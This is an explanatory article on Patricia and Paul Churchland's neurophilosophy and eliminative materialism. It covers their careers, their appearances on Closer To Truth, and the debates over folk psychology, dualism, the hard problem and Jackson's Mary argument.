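# Patricia and Paul Churchland on Closer To Truth: neurophilosophy and eliminative materialism

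## Who are the Churchlands, and what have they said on Closer To Truth?

Patricia and Paul Churchland, a married couple, are Canadian philosophers who spent much of their careers at the University of California, San Diego. They argue that the mind is the brain, and that understanding thinking, feeling and choosing requires learning some neuroscience. Patricia named this approach neurophilosophy in the title of her first book (1986). Paul is best known for eliminative materialism, the view that our everyday way of explaining people by their beliefs and desires is a deeply false theory that neuroscience will replace. *Closer To Truth* is a television and web series of conversations on science and philosophy that Robert Lawrence Kuhn launched on American public television in 2000. Patricia appeared on two of its panels that year. The couple set out most of their views elsewhere, in books and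 articles.

Those views concern the mind-body problem, which has two old answers. Dualists, such as Descartes, hold that the mind, or at least some of its properties, is not physical. Materialists hold that the mind is wholly physical, which in practice means that it is the brain at work. (Patricia often calls materialism "physicalism".) Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining what people do by their beliefs, desires, fears and intentions. For example, we might say that a woman took an umbrella because she believed it would rain and wanted to stay dry. Unlike dualists and many materialists, Paul does not think explanations of this kind are roughly true.

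### Training and careers

Patricia Churchland grew up on a farm in British Columbia. In *The History of Neuroscience in Autobiography* (2024), she recalls that she loved chemistry at school, but her teachers warned her that women did not become chemists. She says she went on to graduate work in philosophy because that was where the scholarships were. She took degrees at the University of British Columbia, Pittsburgh and Oxford. Oxford disappointed her because she wanted to know how minds work, and the philosophers there were focused on the meanings of words.

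Patricia had met Paul in British Columbia. He wrote his doctorate at Pittsburgh under the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, who contrasted the "manifest image" of the world, which includes thoughts and intentions, with the "scientific image" of it. Paul already suspected that explanations by belief and intention might one day change as radically as the idea of an element did when chemists stopped counting earth, air, fire and water as elements. The University of Toronto gave him a job and told him it could not hire Patricia because she was a woman. In 1969 she took a post at the University of Manitoba, where Paul had also found one.

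Patricia Churchland turned to studying the brain in Manitoba, out of frustration. She was trying to learn from a textbook what the thalamus looks like. Nearly all sensory signals pass through this structure on their way to the cortex. She could not assemble the printed slices into a solid object, and threw the book at the wall. The head of neuroanatomy at the medical school let her attend lectures with the first-year students and gave her a human brain to dissect. Neurologists then invited her to their weekly case meetings. One patient she saw would suddenly sob for half a minute or so under stress, then explain that he had felt no sadness. A lesion in his brainstem had separated the weeping from the feeling, though people ordinarily talk as if the two go together.

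She also joined Larry Jordan's laboratory, which studied walking in cats. Jordan's group removed a cat's cerebrum under anaesthesia and held the cat upright in a sling. It still walked on a treadmill and kept pace when the belt sped up. Circuits in the spinal cord produced the rhythm, possibly without relying on any single rhythmic neuron. Paul also took part in the experiments.

The couple moved to San Diego in 1984, and *Neurophilosophy* came out two years later. According to Patricia, most established philosophers loathed or ignored it, while graduate students read it secretly and many scientists, including Francis Crick, welcomed it. She and the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski then wrote *The Computational Brain* (1992), about how networks of neurons might compute. From the 2000s she worked mainly on the biological roots of morality.

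The Churchlands divide their work loosely. Paul came from the philosophy of science, and his guiding question is what happens to an old theory when a better one arrives. His first book was *Scientific Realism and the Plasticity of Mind* (1979). Calisphere, the University of California's archive site, describes him as bringing a "neurocomputational perspective" to old problems about knowledge, science, the mind and ethics. Patricia has worked closer to the laboratory and has argued more often from particular patients, circuits and experiments. In the preface to a later edition of his textbook *Matter and Consciousness*, Paul wrote that the scientific results it covered tend to support the reductive and eliminative kinds of materialism, but he cautioned readers that his opinion was "only one of many alternatives".

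The Churchlands jointly proposed that a brain represents things by patterns of activity across many neurons, and that each pattern can be described as an activation vector, a list of numbers giving how active each unit in a group is at one moment. In a made-up group of three neurons, a grizzly bear might produce the vector (0.9, 0.1, 0.8), a black bear (0.8, 0.2, 0.8) and a shoe (0.1, 0.9, 0.2). If we treat these vectors as points, the two bears lie about 0.14 apart, and the grizzly and the shoe about 1.28. All the points the group can reach make up its state space, and on the Churchlands' proposal, closeness in that space corresponds to the likeness we see between things. The idea matters to them because folk psychology describes a believer as holding a statement to be true, whereas nothing in this account resembles a sentence. Patricia says that the hypothesis was sketchy and that neither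 of them knew how the brain would combine one such space with another.

Patricia described decisions similarly in *Philosophy in the Age of Neuroscience* (1988), using the example of a person choosing a holiday. In her account, neurons act on one another until the network settles into a stable configuration, which is the answer. Then the person says to herself that she has decided to go to Hawaii. Patricia added that people would have to think very differently about choice and responsibility, and that some would find this upsetting.

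### Neurophilosophy as a method

Neurophilosophy uses scientific findings to address traditional questions about the mind. It draws primarily on neuroscience, but in *What is Neurophilosophy and How Did Neurophilosophy Get Started?*, Patricia Churchland also lists evolutionary biology, experimental psychology, genetics, anthropology and behavioural economics. She mainly objects to philosophers who do nothing but analyse concepts. We can clearly define "caloric" as chemists used the word when they believed that heat was a fluid, but no such fluid exists. Clarifying a concept prevents confusion in discussion, but finding out whether it applies to anything takes observation and experiment. She thinks the same is true of "belief", "self-control" and "the will".

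Her essay gives a good example concerning the will. Philosophers have long asked what resolve is, and whether it belongs to a self that is separate from the body and directs it. While preparing a patient for surgery, the neuroscientist Josef Parvizi passed a tiny current into a small region in the middle of the cingulate gyrus, a fold on the inner face of each brain hemisphere. The patient reported a feeling of determination, of mustering courage to deal with a problem. The feeling stopped when Parvizi switched off the current. He could bring it back, and he produced a very similar state in a second patient by stimulating the same region.

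Patricia concludes that the current caused the change in experience. That seems right, but it is weaker than the claim that the feeling is the activity of those neurons. The evidence also comes from only two patients. A dualist can reply that the brain produces the feeling without being identical to it, or that the two merely occur in parallel. Patricia admits that such a position is logically consistent, though she sees no evidence for it. Since a surgeon's electrode can turn resolve on, it is hard to keep asking only whether resolve is a power of the self. The experiment also raises the questions of what this region does when nobody is stimulating it, what other regions drive it, and whether "determination" names one state or several that we lump together.

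The strongest resistance to this approach came from Jerry Fodor and other philosophers who were not defending the existence of a soul. They held that psychology is autonomous, meaning that one can explain the mind without studying the brain, much as one can understand a computer program without knowing about the chips it runs on. Patricia answers that the comparison fails because brains work in parallel and store and process information in the same structures, which change as the animal learns. These differences show that a brain is a poor match for a conventional computer, but not quite that psychologists need neuroscience, since a program can be worth studying on its own whatever machine it runs on. Her better evidence is brain research that changed psychology. Studies of a few patients with damage to the hippocampus on both sides of the brain, who could hardly learn anything new, set off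 a large research programme on how memory works. Imaging and single-neuron studies separated attention into at least three partly independent networks, for alerting, orienting and executive control.

Some critics took Patricia Churchland to be saying that neuroscience is all one needs to understand the mind. She calls this a straw man and says she has claimed only that neuroscience is necessary, not that it is sufficient.

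### The record on Closer To Truth

Both of Patricia's appearances were round-table discussions chaired by Kuhn, and neither was announced as being about the mind. In Closer To Truth's *What Are the Big Questions of Science?*, she joined the evolutionary biologist Francisco Ayala, the astronomy writer Timothy Ferris, the theoretical physicist Steve Koonin and the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson. The panel had to identify the key areas of science and rank them by importance. CUNY TV's title for the same programme is *What Are the Grand Questions of Science?*

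In Closer To Truth's *How Do Breakthroughs Change Science?* the child psychologist Rochel Gelman replaced Koonin, and the other guests stayed. They discussed independent research, how "paradigms" work in science, and whether culture influences what scientists discover. The topic suits the Churchlands because eliminative materialism is a prediction that one body of theory will give way to another. But the published summaries of the two programmes attribute no opinion to any individual guest, and there is no public transcript to show what Patricia said. Kuhn's companion book, *Closer To Truth: Challenging Current Belief* (2000), is the natural place to look for a printed version.

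One remark that Patricia Churchland made to Kuhn survives in print, at the opening of his *A Landscape of Consciousness* (2024): "Out of meat, how do you get thought? That's the grandest question." Kuhn says she was speaking about the hard problem of consciousness, David Chalmers's name for the question of why brain processes come with experience at all. He doesn't give a date or name a programme. The word "grandest" suggests she may have said it on a panel that was ranking the grand questions of science, but this is only a guess. The wording is characteristic of her, because she asks how meat produces thought, taking for granted that it does, and says "thought" where Chalmers would have said "experience".

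Chalmers and John Searle, another prominent philosopher of mind, took part in the series' panels on consciousness in 2000, but neither Churchland did. An episode list that runs to 2023 shows Patricia only in the two round tables, and no appearance by Paul is on record. That record has a small gap, because *Closer To Truth* also streams web-only chats, including nearly 24 hours on the mind, in playlists whose descriptions don't name the guests. The *Appearances, Lectures, Interviews* page on Patricia's own website doesn't list *Closer To Truth*, though it includes an item called "Patricia and Paul Churchland on Consciousness" and interviews by Stephen Colbert and Bill Moyers.

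### The Landscape of Consciousness

The couple have a larger presence in Kuhn's written work than in the series itself. Kuhn took a doctorate in neurophysiology in 1968, on electrical responses in the pathway between thalamus and cortex, and he says he has discussed consciousness with more than 200 scientists and philosophers for the series. In August 2024 he published a review of about 175,000 words in the journal *Progress in Biophysics and Molecular Biology*, aiming to collect every theory of consciousness that met a modest standard of rationality. An anonymous reviewer advised him to cut the purely philosophical and theological theories, but he refused, and the journal printed them all.

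Kuhn arranges the theories on a line from most to least physical, with materialist theories at one end, dualism and idealism (the view that mind is the fundamental reality) towards the other, and two further categories after that. He calls the line a toy model. The website that grew out of the article now covers about 500 theories in 11 categories, according to Closer To Truth, and materialism alone has 13 subcategories. An index to the site, Closer To Truth's *Landscape of Consciousness*, puts 201 of its 462 entries under materialism and 44 under idealism. These counts reflect how finely Kuhn divides each family, not how much support it has, and he does not try to judge between theories.

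He does briefly offer a hunch at the end of the review. His first choice is a mixture of dualism and idealism, and his second is some form of quantum consciousness. His third, "counterintuitively", is a kind of eliminative materialism combined with theories from neurobiology and theories of representation.

Closer To Truth's entry on the Churchlands, *Churchland's Eliminative Materialism*, falls under materialism, in a subcategory for eliminative and illusionist views. Kuhn groups them there with Daniel Dennett and Keith Frankish and describes their position as the "maximalist" form of physicalism. The entry carries Patricia's name and photograph, but its formal definition of eliminative materialism comes from Paul's 1981 article.

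## Does eliminative materialism say that beliefs and consciousness do not exist?

That definition comes from Paul Churchland's *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* (1981), an article about belief, not consciousness. In it, Paul argued that beliefs and desires, as we ordinarily conceive of them, may not exist. Philosophers call these states propositional attitudes because each is an attitude toward a statement. For example, one can believe, hope or fear that it will rain. Paul did not argue that nobody is conscious, and Patricia told Bruno Mölder in *Neuroscience Is Relevant for Philosophy* (2015) that neither of them ever held that view.

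### The argument of 1981

Paul begins by arguing that folk psychology is a theory. When we explain why the woman took her umbrella, we rely on rough laws that connect what people believe and want with what they do. He writes out several of these laws. Anyone who fears that p wants p not to be the case. Anyone who believes p, and believes that if p then q, will also believe q, barring confusion or distraction. Someone who wants p, believes that doing q would bring it about, and is able to do q will do q, unless they have conflicting desires or a better plan. The umbrella example falls under the last law, where p is staying dry and q is taking the umbrella.

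These laws have the same form as laws in physics. A physicist says that a body has a mass of some number of kilograms, and we say that a person believes some statement. The laws of physics use arithmetic to relate the numbers, while these laws use logic to relate the statements. Paul infers that our knowledge of our own minds is only as good as the theory we use to describe them. We may feel certain from introspection that we have beliefs, but people in antiquity felt just as certain that they could see the sphere of the stars turning overhead, and no such sphere exists.

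He then argues that the theory gives us almost no idea what sleep is for, how memory finds the right item in an instant, what mental illness is, or how a fielder catches a ball on the run. Learning is especially hard to explain. If learning means storing and rearranging beliefs, a baby must know how to handle beliefs before it can learn anything, yet that skill is one of the things it has to learn.

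The theory has also barely changed since antiquity. Paul thinks we are hardly better than Sophocles at explaining people's behavior by their beliefs and desires. We even apply the theory to fewer things now, since people once attributed anger to the wind and jealousy to the moon. Its worst failing, in his view, is its isolation from the sciences. Physics, chemistry, evolutionary biology and neuroscience fit together into a single account of human beings, and beliefs and desires so far have no place in it. Alchemy must have looked similarly isolated as modern chemistry took shape.

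Paul concludes that folk psychology is a serious candidate for elimination, and says he can insist on "no stronger conclusion at this stage". The philosopher William Lycan likewise says the Churchlands endorse the view as a "plausible conjecture or good bet".

The evidence for even this cautious conclusion varies in strength. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism*, Terence Horgan and James Woodward objected that a theory can leave much unexplained without being false, and that folk psychology has stimulated fruitful research in psychology. The first point seems right, since nobody offered beliefs and desires as an explanation of sleep. The argument about learning works only against someone who thinks all learning consists in acquiring beliefs, and most people would say that a baby learns to walk without believing anything about walking. Folk psychology's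 isolation is a better reason to doubt it, but isolation can be temporary. Biologists took decades to find a physical basis for Mendel's units of heredity.

Paul Churchland added two more arguments in *Matter and Consciousness*. He argued first that our early folk theories of motion, the heavens, fire and life were badly wrong, so it would be a miracle if we had got the mind, a harder subject, right the first time. This is some reason to doubt folk psychology, although his list leaves out things ordinary people got right, such as that children take after their parents. He also argued that there are far more ways for a successful neuroscience to differ from folk psychology than to match it, which makes elimination more likely from the start. But the same reasoning would have led a physicist in 1800 to expect later physics to eliminate the concept of temperature, which physicists still use.

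### Temperature, caloric and belief

Temperature survived because physicists reduced it, meaning they explained it by a more basic theory and found that the old word named something real. In Paul's account, the new theory must yield principles that closely match the old ones, with new terms replacing the old terms.

Gases show how this works. Experimenters found that the pressure of a thin gas multiplied by its volume rises in proportion to its temperature. In modern notation, PV = NkT, where N is the number of molecules, T is the temperature in kelvins and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. In kinetic theory, physicists start from molecules bouncing off the walls of a container and derive that PV equals two-thirds of N times the average kinetic energy of a molecule as it moves about. The two equations match if that average energy is (3/2)kT, so thermometers were measuring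 the motion of molecules even before physicists had the theory. At 300 kelvins, a warm day, the average energy is about 6.2 × 10⁻²¹ joules per molecule.

For most of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, educated people thought of heat as a fluid, called caloric, that bodies held as a sponge holds water. They used this idea with moderate success to explain expansion, melting and boiling. But physicists could not identify caloric with kinetic energy, because caloric was supposed to be a substance and kinetic energy is a form of motion. They concluded that caloric does not exist.

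Many cases fall between these two. Physicists revised almost all their beliefs about light but never decided that it did not exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia uses the term "revisionary materialism" for the view that some concepts of folk psychology will survive in altered form and others will disappear.

In 1981 Paul treated belief as similar to caloric, a fluid that scientists once used to explain heat and later concluded does not exist. We describe beliefs as if they had the structure of sentences, but he expected neuroscientists to find nothing with that structure governing what the brain does. In one future he imagines, neuroscientists describe a person's state as a set of "solids" in a space of four or five dimensions. Any sentence the person would agree to is a one-dimensional projection of such a solid, like a shadow on a wall. Sentences would still be useful for communicating, but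 the laws of thought would be about the solids.

In another future that Paul imagines, people no longer use sentences. The corpus callosum, which joins the two halves of the brain, has about 200 million fibres. Even at one bit a second per fibre, it would carry 200 million bits a second, compared with fewer than 500 for spoken English. Paul suggests that people whose brains were joined by a similar artificial link might give up speech, and with it the habit of explaining one another's behaviour in terms of beliefs. He tells the story to make elimination imaginable, but it is not evidence that elimination will happen.

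Patricia gives a more concrete argument. A rat knows where its home is but has no language, so its knowledge can't be a relation between its brain and a sentence. Neuroscientists have found cells in the rat's hippocampus that respond when the animal is in a particular place and again when it rehearses a route at rest. She concludes that this kind of knowledge is more like a map than a sentence, and is almost certainly more fundamental than the kind we can state.

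She may well be right about that, but it doesn't follow that there are no beliefs. A person who knows her way home as a rat does may also believe that Ottawa is the capital of Canada. Daniel Dennett and others also deny that talking about beliefs in everyday life commits anyone to sentences in the head. Paul's image of the shadow suggests that belief is unlike caloric, since he grants that the sentences carry real information about the states behind them. One could describe that future by saying that beliefs exist and that we had a poor idea of what they were. Stephen Stich, once a supporter of eliminative materialism, came to doubt that there is any principled rule for how wrong a theory must be before its terms refer to nothing. Without such a rule, belief seems to belong somewhere in the middle of the range, and only a much more complete neuroscience could move it to the caloric end.

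### Objections and replies

Lynne Rudder Baker and other critics argue that eliminative materialism refutes itself because asserting something requires believing it, so anyone who asserts that there are no beliefs has at least one. Paul replies that this assumes the folk theory of assertion, which is part of what he questions. He borrows a parallel from Patricia. In the seventeenth century, people thought that a substance called vital spirit made things alive. A defender of vital spirit could have argued that a sceptic's denial cannot be true, because a man without vital spirit is dead and a dead man's noises mean nothing. The argument fails because the sceptic may be alive for some other reason.

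Paul's reply works as a matter of logic, but he still needs an account of what people are doing when they assert things, and of what makes an assertion true, that makes no use of belief. Paul Boghossian made a version of this point, arguing that the reasons for denying that thoughts have content apply equally to sentences, which makes it unclear how anyone could call folk psychology false. Michael Devitt and Georges Rey answered that Boghossian assumes a theory of meaning that eliminativists can reject. In their view, the difficulty of building another theory makes eliminativism implausible but not incoherent. Eliminativists have yet to explain assertion without belief, whereas biologists who gave up vital spirit could eventually explain life in another way.

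A more serious problem is that folk psychology predicts behavior well. If a friend promises on Monday to meet you at the station at noon on Friday, you can predict where she will be then, and no neuroscientist could do as well by examining her brain. Jerry Fodor and others conclude that folk psychology must be roughly true. Paul answers that false theories can look successful. Alchemists had some control over their materials, but this came more from practical skills they learned as apprentices than from their theory of spirits.

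That shows success doesn't guarantee truth, but success is still evidence of it. Paul suggests that we may owe our successes to "selective application and forced interpretation". That might explain why people trust horoscopes, but it doesn't explain why the friend turns up at the station. His own account of reduction also counts against him, because he says we identify the old thing with the new one where the old framework worked adequately. He compares folk psychology's failure with brain-damaged patients to the failure of Newton's mechanics near the speed of light. But engineers still use Newton's mechanics, and nobody has concluded that mass doesn't exist. The Churchlands answer this objection less well than any of the others.

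Robert Gordon and Alvin Goldman deny that we use a theory at all. They think we predict what others will do by simulating them. We feed pretend beliefs and desires into our own decision-making, see what we would choose, and expect the other person to choose the same. If there is no theory, they argue, there is nothing that could prove false. Psychologists have offered evidence on both sides. Three-year-olds have trouble grasping that someone else has a false belief, as one might expect if they were using their own knowledge to simulate others. But Alison Gopnik and Henry Wellman found that children's understanding of minds develops in stages that resemble the stages of acquiring a theory.

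The Stanford Encyclopedia offers eliminativists a good reply, which is that even someone who understands others by using their own mind as a model needs the concept of a belief, and a concept can be empty without belonging to a theory, as the concept of a cherub is. This reply keeps elimination possible, but it weakens Paul's reasons for expecting it. Stagnation is a fault in a theory, but if we understand one another by using our own minds as models, it is no surprise that we do it much as Sophocles did. Patricia now calls folk psychology a theory only in a "very, very weak and loose sense", and is content to call it an "explanatory framework". The looser that sense is, the less we can learn from comparing folk psychology with alchemy.

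Functionalists object on different grounds. They define a mental state by its causes and effects, so that pain, for instance, is the state that injury causes and that leads to distress and wincing. Neurons might play this role in humans and some other material might play it in Martians, so functionalists argue that a theory about neurons could not replace the more general description. Paul replies with an imaginary alchemist who argues the same way. Alchemists held that a spirit called mercury made metals shiny and easy to melt. The imaginary alchemist redefines "ensouled by mercury" as the state of being shiny, melting when heated and so on. He points out that many substances can be in this state and concludes that chemistry can never replace alchemy.

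This reply is convincing, because the same defence could protect any bad theory. Eliminative materialism is also compatible with the idea that minds consist in some functional organisation. Paul claims that the right description of that organisation will look very little like folk psychology. Variety of materials needn't prevent reduction either. Temperature is one thing in a gas, another in a solid, where molecules vibrate in place, and another in a vacuum, where there are no molecules, and physicists give a separate reduction for each. Still, the story of the alchemist doesn't show that belief is as bad a concept as ensoulment, and Paul needs his original complaints to show that.

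He gives a similar answer to Dennett and others who treat folk psychology as a standard of rational thinking that people sometimes fail to meet. He says its laws rest on logical relations just as the gas law rests on arithmetical ones, and that this doesn't make them standards. Some describe things we don't admire, such as the law that people who want something with all their heart are shattered to learn they won't get it.

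### What the Churchlands deny

Closer To Truth defines eliminative materialism as the view that our ordinary ideas about the mind mislead us and that consciousness is "a kind of illusion" that the brain produces. The first part is a mild version of what Paul wrote in his 1981 article, but the second part does not appear there. He says that materialists used to find emotions and qualia, the felt qualities of experience, hardest to explain, but that those barriers were now dissolving and the dispute had moved on to propositional attitudes, such as beliefs and desires. Lycan describes the same shift, from an older eliminativism that denied sensations to one in the 1980s that denied beliefs and desires.

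The idea of an illusion fits Keith Frankish's view better. He holds that when we look inward, we misrepresent our experiences as having a felt quality that they lack. Someone can accept this and still think beliefs exist, or deny that beliefs exist and also reject Frankish's theory. Closer To Truth groups the two views together, yet it also credits Patricia's *Neurophilosophy* with arguing for a "complete reductionist account of consciousness". These descriptions are hard to reconcile because only something real can be reduced. Physicists could reduce temperature, but not caloric, which does not exist.

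Patricia's own statements support the reductionist description. She told Mölder that in the terms of the 1980s she and Paul were identity theorists about consciousness: they suspected it was a function of patterns of activity in the brain. She told Richard Marshall that mental states are "in all probability" processes and activities of the brain. As early as 1995, in *Can Neurobiology Teach us Anything about Consciousness?*, she listed being aware among the real capacities of nervous systems that scientists had yet to explain, along with learning, planning and dreaming.

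Patricia blames the misunderstanding on philosophers who hadn't read the papers or who deliberately misread them, which is only partly fair. In the 1981 article, Paul asks what it would mean to eliminate "not just the comparatively straightforward idioms for sensation" but propositional attitudes too, which implies that our talk of sensations would be eliminated first. In *Matter and Consciousness*, he lists fear, sensation, pain and joy beside belief among the concepts that, on the eliminativist view, will be discarded as the concept of witches was. That list is hard to reconcile with Patricia's assurance to Mölder that "fear" was never going to disappear.

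However, we can give up a concept without denying that something happens when people apply it. Astronomers gave up the concept of the turning sphere, but the lights in the night sky are still there. Likewise, a toothache would still hurt even if neuroscientists came to describe it in terms we wouldn't recognise. Patricia argued in an early paper that the concept of consciousness might change in this way, for instance if there turned out to be several kinds of it. So the Churchlands accept that consciousness exists but doubt that we already describe it correctly. Paul's doubt about belief went further in 1981, when he thought there might be no such states to describe.

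The couple's name for their position has also shifted. Serdal Tümkaya (2021), in *Churchland, Nagel, and Their Severe Critique of Folk Psychology*, finds "eliminative materialism" in 1981, "revisionary materialism" in Patricia's 1986 book, and "revisionary or eliminative materialism" in a 1998 remark by Paul. Patricia wrote in 1994 that they had preferred "revisionary" but decided not to use it. Tümkaya concludes that the Churchlands were only ever predicting very heavy revision. This fits Patricia's writings well but understates the 1981 article, where Paul imagines a future in which "there simply are no law-governed states of the kind" that folk psychology describes.

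By 2015 Patricia had stopped calling herself an eliminative materialist, because "everybody misunderstands it", and she wished she and Paul had never used the word "eliminate". They took the word from Richard Rorty, she said, because they were "nobodies in Manitoba" and didn't feel entitled to coin a term. The changes she now points to are modest. People distinguish their memory for facts from their memory for skills, and psychiatrists no longer diagnose hysteria. Self-control seems to come in at least two forms, since some rats that are good at waiting for a reward are bad at cancelling an action they have begun, and the brain circuits for the two only partly overlap. Except in the case of hysteria, scientists have divided a familiar category without showing that the thing it names doesn't exist.

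The couple do seem to differ, though this may owe as much to the 34 years between their statements as to any disagreement. In 1981, Paul expected desires to be eliminated along with beliefs. In 2015, Patricia thought the notion of a goal "very robust" and unlikely to change much, and a goal is close to what most people mean by a desire. She presented this as what they had both always thought, saying that how much the folk theory would change "always was" an open question for them. When Mölder asked whether the two had ever had a big difference of opinion, she recalled an early one about whether any statements are true purely by virtue of their meaning, which took them weeks to settle.

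## Why do the Churchlands reject dualism and the hard problem?

Both Churchlands reject dualism because they think nobody has identified anything that a non-physical mind does, and that the brain already does much of what dualists say only such a mind can do. They also reject David Chalmers's claim that consciousness poses a uniquely hard problem. This second position is harder to defend, because Chalmers can accept nearly all the evidence they bring against older kinds of dualism.

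### The case against dualism

Substance dualists, such as Descartes, think the mind is a separate thing from the body, while property dualists think only that physical science cannot explain some of the brain's properties, such as being in pain. Paul's arguments in *Matter and Consciousness* are stronger against substance dualism than against property dualism.

Paul Churchland first argues that materialism is simpler. A materialist needs one kind of substance and one kind of property, while a dualist needs two kinds of substance, two kinds of property, or both. Paul grants that this doesn't settle much while neither side can explain everything. He puts more weight on how little dualists explain. Neuroscientists know what the brain is made of, how neurons make one another fire, and which injuries leave a person unable to read or to recognise faces. Dualists have no comparable account of what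 a mind is made of or what laws it obeys, and Paul calls dualism "an empty space waiting for a genuine theory of mind". Descartes saw that he had to explain how something with no mass and no position could move matter.

His third argument is based on the mind's dependence on the brain. If a separate mind did our reasoning and used the brain only to receive sensations and move the body, brain damage might blind or paralyse people, but it should not impair their reasoning. Yet alcohol and dementia impair reasoning, lithium changes moods, and a blow to the head can end consciousness. A substance dualist might reply that the mind needs the brain in order to reason, as a pianist needs a piano. But the more mental functions depend on the brain, the less reason there is to believe in a separate mind. Paul admits that this argument doesn't count against property dualism, since property dualists also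 think that mental activity takes place in the brain.

Paul's last argument, from evolution, targets both views. Human beings are the physical outcome of a physical process, so he sees neither need nor room for anything non-physical in them. Patricia also questions the belief that only humans have souls. She points out that Neanderthals typically had larger brains than ours and interbred with our ancestors, and that ravens and rats solve complex problems, apparently without souls.

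This is a good argument against souls, but a property dualist has an answer to it. If a law of nature connects certain kinds of brain activity with experience, then evolution produced experience when it produced those brains. Paul considers a version of this idea, in which mental properties are as fundamental as electric charge. Physicists once hoped to explain charge mechanically, but ended up accepting it as a basic property. Paul objects that charge appears everywhere from the smallest particles upwards, whereas mental properties appear only in large and highly organised systems. This objection makes the idea less plausible but doesn't refute it, and Chalmers later defended something close to it.

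Patricia's most dramatic evidence comes from split-brain patients. Surgeons cut the corpus callosum in people whose epilepsy had not responded to drugs, to stop seizures spreading from one hemisphere to the other. Michael Gazzaniga and other researchers then tested each hemisphere separately. In a typical experiment, they briefly flashed a word to the left of where the patient was looking, so that only the right hemisphere received it. The patient, whose left hemisphere controlled speech, would say she had seen nothing. Yet her left hand, controlled by the right hemisphere, could pick out the object the word named.

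Patricia asks why cutting nerve fibres should confine knowledge to one hemisphere if mental states are not brain states. A single soul in touch with both hemispheres ought to have the knowledge in both. Gazzaniga concluded that consciousness itself can be split. But in 2017 Yair Pinto and colleagues reported on two patients who could say, or indicate with either hand, whether something had appeared anywhere in view, although they couldn't compare things on the left with things on the right. The surgery clearly divides much of perception, but whether it leaves two conscious subjects is still in dispute, and a property dualist could accept either answer.

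Many people believe in dualism simply because experience doesn't seem like brain activity. Paul replies that a red apple doesn't look like a mass of molecules reflecting light at certain wavelengths, yet that is what its surface is. Introspection may likewise miss the fine detail of our own states, so we can't infer what the mind is from how it seems to us. But while a scientist studying apples can ignore how they look to people, one studying experience has to explain how things seem.

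### The hard problem

Chalmers builds his case on that difference. In *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness* (1997), he describes the "easy" problems as explaining how we perform functions such as telling things apart, combining information or reporting our own states. These problems may be very difficult, but scientists solve them once they find the mechanism that performs the function and show how it works. The hard problem is to explain why performing any such function comes with experience. Even if we knew exactly how the brain registers an injury, pulls the hand away and produces the words "that hurts", we could still ask why it hurts. Chalmers thinks we can consistently describe a world physically identical to ours in which nobody experiences anything, and he infers that physical facts alone don't explain experience.

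Patricia's *The Hornswoggle Problem* (1996) replies to an earlier statement of this view. To hornswoggle someone is to trick them. She asks why anyone should separate the "easy" capacities from consciousness. People often don't notice something until they attend to it, so attention may be part of consciousness, and short-term memory may be another part. If so, explaining the "easy" capacities would explain some of consciousness, and nobody can rule that out by definition.

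She also doubts that conscious experiences form a well-defined class. Everyone agrees that a brick landing on a bare foot feels like something. But the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe held that we know where our limbs are without any special feeling of their position, while Patricia thinks that clenched fingers feel different from unclenched ones. It is even less clear whether moving one's eyes or having any given thought has a feeling of its own.

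Chalmers has good answers to both points. He agrees that attention is closely tied to experience, and says that attention therefore has an easy part and a hard part. He also accepts that borderline cases exist, but thinks they don't make the brick any easier to explain.

Patricia mainly objects that philosophers treat their own ignorance as evidence. She argues that not understanding something doesn't show that science can never explain it, and that being unable to imagine an explanation is only a fact about us. The night before, she had heard a rapping noise in the woods that she couldn't identify, but it would have been silly to conclude that it came from another world when it might have been a raccoon at the compost bin. She is equally unimpressed by arguments that rely on imagining people who behave as we do but feel nothing. Someone could also claim to imagine a gas whose molecules move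 fast but which isn't hot, and physicists would be right to ignore him.

Patricia Churchland points out that scientists have often misjudged which problems were hard. Astronomers thought a small unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit was a minor nuisance, but explaining it took Einstein's theory of gravity. Finding out what stars are made of looked impossible, because nobody could fetch a sample, until researchers learned to identify elements by the light they give off. Before 1953, many biologists expected to explain how proteins fold before they explained heredity, but discovering the structure of DNA let them explain heredity first. The supposedly easy problems were also unsolved. For example, a person's signature is recognisable whether she writes it with her hand, foot or mouth, and neuroscientists couldn't say how the brain stores a pattern that such different muscles can carry out.

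These examples should make anyone wary of predicting that neuroscientists will fail. But Chalmers denies that he argues from ignorance, and says his point is about what kind of question we are asking. We don't yet know how the brain turns sensations into movements, but we know that describing the right mechanism would explain it. He sees no guarantee that any amount of knowledge about mechanisms would explain experience.

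Patricia's high-school biology teacher was a vitalist, a believer in a vital spirit, who couldn't imagine how anyone could get life out of dead molecules. He was wrong, and she thinks people who can't imagine getting experience out of neurons may be making the same mistake. Chalmers disputes a similar comparison made by Daniel Dennett. He says vitalists wondered how a merely physical thing could grow, adapt and reproduce. These are all functions, so biologists answered the vitalists by explaining them, and nobody went on to ask why an organism that did all these things was also alive.

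Patricia's teacher fits this description, since he too was asking how molecules could do something. So the comparison supports her warning about imagination, but it doesn't show that explaining functions will be enough for consciousness. She could reply that life seems obviously to consist of functions only because biology succeeded, and that our descendants may see experience the same way. That is possible, but it is a hope about a future explanation, and Chalmers can reasonably ask what that explanation would be like.

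### What Mary doesn't know

In 1982, the philosopher Frank Jackson argued against materialism with a thought experiment. Mary is a neuroscientist who has spent her whole life in a black, white and grey room. She has learned every physical fact about colour vision from books and a black-and-white screen. When she first sees a tomato, she seems to learn what it is like to see red. If she does, some facts about colour vision are not physical.

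In *Reduction, Qualia, and the Direct Introspection of Brain States* (1985), Paul replies that the argument uses "knows" in two senses. Mary's knowledge of the brain is mastery of a large set of true sentences. She lacks something more like a representation of red in the part of her brain that handles colour, or an ability to pick red out by sight. She could gain that without there being anything new in the world to know about, because she would know the same brain state in a second way. Patricia says more bluntly that nobody should expect reading about activity in the visual cortex to produce that activity.

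Paul supports his reply with a parody in which minds are made of a non-physical "ectoplasm" and Mary has learned everything about it. She still wouldn't know what red looks like, so by Jackson's reasoning dualism would be false too. The parody shows that Mary's story is not specifically an argument for souls. It might show that no description of any kind of stuff can tell someone what red is like, which many of Jackson's sympathisers would accept.

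The charge of ambiguity shows that Jackson's conclusion doesn't follow from the story alone, but it doesn't quite show that Mary learns no new fact. When she sees the tomato, she might say that she has found out what other people's experiences were like all along. Paul would call that an old fact known in a new way, but to make this convincing he needs independent reasons to think that experiences are brain states. Jackson later gave up his conclusion.

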